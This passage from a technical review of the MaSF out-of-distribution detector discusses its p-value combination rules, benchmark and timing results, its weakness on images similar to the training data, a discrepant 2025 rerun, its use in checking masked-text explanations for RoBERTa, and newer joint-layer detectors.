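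The paper also uses the wrong constant for the harmonic mean. It multiplies the mean by ln 3, or 1.10, but combining three tests requires 2.75. This does not affect the AUROC, but it invalidates the false-alarm guarantee for the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean, used for the main results, has the correct constant of 2.

Two features of the detector limit how useful the guarantee is in practice. First, the detector switches off neurons in steps of five, which allows only about six different results per layer, so many questions tie. In a test on the middle layer of the eye model, switching off at most ten neurons changed the answers to 59% of normal questions. If switching off the first five were enough to change the answers to 30% of normal questions, for example, the smallest p-value that layer could produce would be 0.30. A 5% test might then flag almost nothing, and this would not show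 up in the AUROC.

The other is that some answers never change. In the late layer of the eye model, 44% of answers to normal questions stayed the same even with all 30 neurons removed, which leaves the p-value undefined. The detector then combines only the defined p-values, but the guarantee applies to a set of layers chosen before the question is known. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit for the eye model but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for the mental health model.

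### Guaranteed rules and recalibrated rules

Rules that are valid under any dependence have to allow for the worst case, which real layers probably never approach. For the dense set, doubling the arithmetic mean of the p-values gives 0.27. Fisher gives 0.008 if the layers are independent and, by Brown's approximation, about 0.09 if the log terms have a correlation of 0.5. In this example, the guarantee therefore makes the combined p-value about three times as large even when the layers are strongly correlated.

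A detector that ranks its final statistic against those of held-out normal images does not need the constants, so it can use whichever rule best separates OOD images from normal ones.

The guaranteed rules usually do not save held-out data. Their guarantee requires a valid p-value from every layer, and computing those p-values also takes held-out images. MaSF needs held-out images only for its final ranking, so an operator with 1,000 of them could use them all under either approach.

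Recalibration can also protect against an unlucky calibration set, with a less strict cut-off than the corrections of Magesh and colleagues. With 800 held-out images, lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.04 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for nine calibration sets in ten. Magesh and colleagues' corrections can lower the effective level to 0.8%, partly because they also cover the worst possible dependence between scores.

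The guaranteed rules are more useful when nobody can run the whole detector on a common set of normal images. Suppose three companies each supply a detector that returns a valid p-value but keep their calibration data private, and the operator has no normal images. The operator can't measure how the p-values depend on each other, but can still double their average or multiply the smallest by three to get a valid combined p-value. Once the operator has collected a few hundred normal images, ranking a new image's Fisher or Simes statistic among theirs will usually detect more out-of-distribution inputs.

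## Detection results, computing cost and failures

In 2022, Haroush and colleagues compared MaSF with four other detectors on the 18 cases they had used for the ablation. The benchmark dates from 2018 and uses small photographs and older networks, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

### The 2022 benchmark

The table shows the detection rates that Haroush and colleagues reported at a 5% false alarm rate. The Mahalanobis detector adds up weighted distances from the class averages at several layers, and ResFlow replaces that detector's Gaussian model with a learned density.

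| Detector | Average | Lowest of the 18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| ResFlow | 89.6% | 48.9% |
| GRAM | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector beat MaSF on networks trained on house numbers, averaging 98.4% against 97.4%, but it did badly on networks trained on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-34, it caught only 41.9% to 70.3% of the OOD images. Haroush and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images to estimate large covariance matrices.

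MaSF beat GRAM in 12 of the 18 cases, tied in one and lost in five. Almost all of its 1.5-point average lead comes from the six cases that pair house numbers with CIFAR photographs. In the remaining 12 cases, where the OOD images are resized TinyImageNet or LSUN pictures, the two detectors' averages differ by less than 0.2 points.

MaSF's lead over GRAM nearly disappears in a larger evaluation from the same paper, which tests the six networks on 15 OOD data sets each. These include sketches, textures, handwritten characters, random noise and the cropped pictures, which are harder to detect than the resized ones. MaSF averaged 88.5%, GRAM 88.3% and softmax probability 51.4%. GRAM had a slightly higher AUROC, 96.8% against MaSF's 96.3%.

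So MaSF's accuracy is about the same as GRAM's. Its clearer advantage is speed.

### Computing cost

Haroush and colleagues timed the computation of the detectors' statistics on MobileNet-V2, a convolutional network designed for phones. They ran the network on a desktop graphics card, with one image at a time and 1,000 classes.

| Computation | Time per image | Relative to the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
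| Forward pass of the network | 12.4 ms | 1 |
| MaSF statistic | 11.6 ms | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis statistic | 28.7 ms | 2.3 |
| GRAM statistic | 393.6 ms | 31.6 |

If the statistic is computed after the forward pass, MaSF roughly doubles the time per image to 24 ms and GRAM raises it to 406 ms. The time reported for Mahalanobis excludes a preprocessing step that the detector used in the benchmark. That step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass.

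The size of GRAM's matrices explains most of the difference. One early layer of MobileNet-V2 has 96 channels, each a 112 by 112 grid. MaSF reads the layer's 1.2 million activations once to find the maximums. A Gram matrix needs the product of every pair of channels at every position, which takes about 116 million multiplications, or half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry. GRAM repeats this for ten powers of the activations. The network's entire forward pass takes only about 300 million multiplications.

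The MaSF figure covers finding the maximums and sorting, but not looking up the p-values. The lookup involves little arithmetic, since finding a value's place among some 30 stored percentiles takes about five comparisons for each of MobileNet-V2's roughly 17,000 channels. But fetching the percentiles from memory also takes time, so the total time MaSF takes on this network is unknown.

Storage could be a bigger problem on a phone. With 17,000 channels, 1,000 classes and 30 percentiles, the detector has to store about 500 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes at four bytes each. The network has about 3.5 million weights, which take up 14 megabytes. Using a random 10% of the channels would cut the detector's storage to 200 megabytes and, in theory, its computing time to a tenth, although Haroush and colleagues did not time this version.

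They also say that MaSF could run on separate hardware while the network is still working, because it needs no matrix multiplication. This is only partly true of the version they tested. The detector can find each layer's maximums as soon as the layer finishes, but it needs the predicted class to choose the percentiles, and the network predicts the class last. The percentile lookup and the sorting therefore have to wait, unless the detector computes p-values for every class.

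### Images close to the training data

MaSF's main weakness is OOD images that closely resemble the training data. The table shows detection rates for ResNet-34 from the larger evaluation.

| Training data | OOD images | Softmax probability | GRAM | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 37.0% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of places | 40.1% | 76.4% | 78.7% |
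| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.7% | 38.3% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 17.8% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of places | 19.6% | 41.7% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 9.6% | 5.7% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different classes, but both come from the same collection of small web photographs, so their images have similar colours, sharpness and backgrounds. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Softmax probability, which takes almost no computation, detected three times as many.

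Haroush and colleagues attribute this to the two data sets sharing the basic features that early layers detect. Only the last layers respond to specific classes, and the last layer of ResNet-34 contributes one of more than 30 terms to the Fisher statistic. If the other terms vary as they do for normal images, their variation hides the evidence from that layer.

The null hypothesis may add to the problem. Mislabelled normal images tend to look abnormal for their predicted class, and CIFAR-100 classifiers mislabel far more than 5% of normal images. Those images could account for all the allowed false alarms and raise the threshold so high that few CIFAR-10 images reach it.

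Changing how the network is trained can help more than changing the detector. Haroush and colleagues also tested networks trained with outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of example OOD images. When the network was trained this way on CIFAR-10, softmax probability detected 73.8% of CIFAR-100 images and MaSF detected 25.3%. When it was trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rates for CIFAR-10 images were only 20.1% and 3.5%.

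Since softmax probability misses random noise and MaSF misses new classes of similar photographs, an operator could run both. Flagging an image when either p-value is 0.025 or less keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, provided both p-values are valid. The drawback is that each detector has a stricter threshold than it would if used alone at the same false-alarm rate.

### Giving the last layer more weight

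Another remedy is to change the weights in the Fisher statistic. With layer values p₁ to p_L, the weighted version is

T = −2 × (w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + w_L ln p_L)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Equal weights give the same ranking of images as the ordinary statistic. In a network with 36 layers, giving the last layer 25% of the total weight makes it count about as much as 12 other layers combined. The table shows how different shares affected results for similar images.

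| Network and training data | OOD images | Softmax probability | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 40.6% | 23.7% | 30.4% | 40.9% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.7% | 34.7% | 37.8% | 41.8% | 40.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 18.4% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 7.0% | 4.2% | 0% |

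A share of 25% is enough to overtake softmax probability for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but no share helps much for those trained on CIFAR-100. The largest shares also lowered the average detection rate on the 18 benchmark cases, to 72.2% with a share of 50% and 58.1% with 75%. A share of 10% looks like the best compromise, because it improved all four cases in the table relative to 5% without lowering the benchmark average. But this choice also relies on the test data.

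Coarse p-values cannot fully explain the drop to zero with ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 at shares of 50% and 75%, although Haroush and colleagues give that explanation. DenseNet has the same numbers of classes and images, yet at a share of 50% it still detected 72.5% to 81.5% of the benchmark's OOD images.

The final ranking probably matters too. For the benchmark, the detector ranked each image's combined statistic against those of the training images, so every image that scored above all 500 training images in its class received the same lowest p-value. If more than 5% of normal test images fall in this tied group, detection at 5% false alarms drops to zero.

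The AUROC limits how large the group of tied normal images can be. An OOD image can at best tie with a normal image in this group, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC cannot exceed one minus half the group's share of normal images. With a last-layer share of 50%, the AUROC reached 90.0% on one of the OOD data sets, so the group must have contained between 5% and 20% of normal images.

ResNet-34 may have fitted its training images more closely than DenseNet did, which would make more new images look different from every training image in the last layer. If so, breaking ties with the combined statistic would restore some of the lost detection. Ranking against held-out images should also help.

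### A rerun with a very different result

Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues reran MaSF in 2025 to compare it with DROOD, their detector that adds up log densities over channels. For each layer, DROOD computes one such sum per class, uses these sums to measure an image's average distance to the five nearest training images, and converts that distance to a p-value. It then multiplies the p-values of all layers, which ranks images as Fisher's test does. They used the number of neighbours that gave the best results, which may slightly overstate DROOD's performance.

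The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 images that networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected, calculated from the published FPR95 figures. The ODIN detector rescales the softmax and slightly alters the input.

| Network | ODIN | Mahalanobis | MaSF | DROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 47.1% | 62.5% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet | 44.6% | 43.6% | 57.2% | 74.4% |
| Vision transformer | 83.1% | not tested | 98.0% | 99.9% |

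For ResNet-34, MaSF's rate is more than twice the original 32.4%. The two papers agree closely on the easier OOD data sets. With ResNet-34, the rerun detected at least 99.6% of house numbers, LSUN scenes and TinyImageNet pictures, and the original detected at least 98.4%.

The two protocols differ in several ways:

| | Original, 2022 | Rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Ready-made networks from the 2018 benchmark | Other networks, with 95.1% accuracy for ResNet-34 and 94.0% for DenseNet |
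| Normal images for calibration | The training images | 40,000 training and 10,000 validation images |
| OOD images | CIFAR-100 test images | CIFAR-100 test images |
| MaSF program | The original | Run by Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues, with few details published |

The AUROC also differs widely between the original and the rerun, so the threshold is not the cause. With ResNet-34, the AUROC was between 82% and 83% in the original and 96.4% in the rerun. With DenseNet, it was 69.7% in the original and 89.9% in the rerun.

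There is also no sign that the rerun's images were much easier to tell apart. ODIN had an AUROC of 85.9% with the new ResNet-34, about the same as the 86.4% for plain softmax probability in the original. Only the detectors that use the network's internal activations did much better.

The rerun may have given late layers more influence, for example by monitoring fewer early ones. This could explain part of the gap, but in the original experiments even the best last-layer share raised detection with ResNet-34 to only 41.8%. The different calibration images may also have contributed. They made almost no difference in the validity experiment of Haroush and colleagues, but that experiment did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

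The remaining possibilities are the networks' weights, how the images were prepared and the details of the MaSF program. The original paper found low detection rates with several architectures, and GRAM detected only 38.3% of the images with the original ResNet-34, so an error confined to the original MaSF program is unlikely. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and the published details are not enough to explain it. Running both programs on both sets of networks would show whether the networks or the programs are responsible. Until then, the 80% figure is poor evidence that MaSF can handle similar images.

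The vision transformer's 98.0% is easier to believe, but it is probably only partly due to MaSF. The network classifies CIFAR-10 with 98.5% accuracy, which normally requires pre-training on a much larger image collection. A network pre-trained this way may already have learned features that separate the classes of CIFAR-100 from those of CIFAR-10. ODIN, which uses only the network's output, also improved, from 47.1% with ResNet-34 to 83.1% with the transformer.

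### Checking masked text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) used MaSF outside image recognition, to check an experiment on language models. The experiment tested whether explanations of a model's predictions are faithful, meaning that the words an explanation marks as important determined the prediction. One test is to replace those words with a mask symbol. If the explanation is faithful, the model's performance should fall further than when random words are masked.

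A text full of masks may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's performance could fall for that reason alone. Madsen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on masked text. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half, drawing a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. The fine-tuning did not reduce performance on ordinary text.

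They then used MaSF to test whether masked text had become in-distribution:

1. Mask validation texts at random, as in training, and record the distribution of each coordinate of the model's embeddings.
2. Mask the test texts according to an explanation, starting with the words it ranks as most important.
3. Use the Simes and Fisher tests to compute one p-value for each test text.
4. Combine the p-values of all the test texts with another Simes test.

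The last step tests the global null that every masked test text is in-distribution. This step has a better theoretical basis than the Simes test within a layer, because Bates and colleagues' proof of positive dependence requires independence, and separate texts are plausibly independent.

Madsen and colleagues ran the check on 16 data sets. The masked texts consistently passed only when the model had been through masked fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the test generally rejected them. These rejections suggest that the test can detect out-of-distribution inputs, since a test with no power would pass everything.

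BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, was an exception. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model retained what it had learned about the mask symbol in its original training, because BoolQ's 7,542 training examples were too few to overwrite it.

The test also rejected fully masked texts from a few data sets, including the artificial reasoning task bAbI-2, even after masked fine-tuning. Yet on fully masked text the model did at least as well as always giving the most common answer, which is about the best anyone could expect. Madsen and colleagues blame the rejections on the calibration data, because very few validation texts are completely masked when masking rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The same problem occurs when a camera's calibration images include few night scenes.

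Passing the test is weaker evidence on small data sets because empirical p-values have a minimum. As with the channels of a layer, test texts at the minimum can make the Simes test reject at the 5% level on their own only if they make up at least 1/(0.05 × (n + 1)) of all test texts, where n is the number of validation texts. BoolQ has 1,885 validation texts and 3,270 test texts, so 35 test texts at the minimum are enough. CommitmentBank, the smallest data set, has 50 validation texts and 56 test texts, so 22 test texts would have to be at the minimum if the calibration counts each validation text once.

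### Modelling layers jointly

By 2026, some multi-layer detectors no longer combined a separate score for each layer. *MM++* computes a single distance for several layers together, although *Prototype Fusion* still averages layer scores. *MM++* does not include MaSF among its ten baselines, and it uses larger networks trained on ImageNet, so its figures are not comparable with those from the 2022 benchmark.

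The detector first scales each layer's features to length one, so that a layer with large activations cannot dominate. It then measures how evenly the variation within classes is spread across the directions in each layer. A sharp fall in evenness from one layer to the next suggests that the network is discarding details irrelevant to the classes. The standard version uses the layer with the sharpest fall and the last feature layer.

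Let a and b be an image's deviations from a class average in the two layers. The squared distance is

d² = aᵀP₁₁a + bᵀP₂₂b + 2aᵀP₁₂b

P₁₁, P₂₂ and P₁₂ are blocks of the inverse of the joint covariance matrix. The last term depends on how the two layers normally vary together, and a sum of separate layer scores has no such term. In the earlier example, where two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance is 45 for the pair (1.5, −1.5) and 2.4 for the pair (1.5, 1.5). Adding the separate squared scores gives 4.5 for both pairs.

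The table compares the detection rates of the two-layer detector and Mahalanobis++ at 5% false alarms. Mahalanobis++ computes the same kind of distance, but from the last feature layer alone. The networks were trained on a version of ImageNet in which many classes are rare. NINCO contains images of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains photographs of known classes with added noise, blur and similar damage.

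| Network | NINCO, last layer | NINCO, two layers | ImageNet-C, last layer | ImageNet-C, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 52.7% | 56.8% | 27.0% | 46.2% |
| EVA02-S14 | 49.7% | 27.1% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Swin-T | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.0% | 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 43.5% | 44.4% | 35.7% | 43.6% |

The second layer greatly improves detection of damaged photographs but helps little with new objects. For EVA02-S14, it nearly halves the detection of new objects. On OpenImage-O, another set of unfamiliar objects, that network's detection rate fell from 79.7% to 33.0%. MaSF has a similar trade-off because its earlier layers help with noise and texture but dilute the evidence about classes.

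*MM++* describes ImageNet-C as "near-OOD", but it poses a different problem from the one MaSF has with CIFAR images. ImageNet-C alters the appearance of images from classes the network was trained on, whereas CIFAR-100 contains classes that are new to a CIFAR-10 network, in images similar to its training data. Joint modelling's results on ImageNet-C therefore don't show that it solves MaSF's problem.

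It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the cross-layer term. The closest comparison is with X-Mahalanobis, which adds up separate distances over the layers. With ViT-B/16 and the rare-class version of ImageNet, the joint detector had a slightly higher average AUROC (83.9% against 83.5%) but a lower detection rate (49.8% against 52.1%). With the ordinary version of ImageNet and other OOD data, X-Mahalanobis had a detection rate of 74.5%, against 64.0% for the joint detector. However, X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the classifier and uses more layers. A cleaner test would compare the joint distance with the sum of the separate distances for the same two layers.

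Joint modelling also depends heavily on how well the detector estimates the covariance matrix. On ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, the last layer alone had an AUROC of 74.9%. Adding a second layer raised this to 76.1% with the plain estimate and to 84.4% with shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards equal variances and no correlations. MaSF never estimates correlations, so it avoids this difficulty and can use every layer of a network when there are only a few hundred images per class.

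The final ranking works for any statistic, so a detector could also calibrate the joint distance on held-out normal images.
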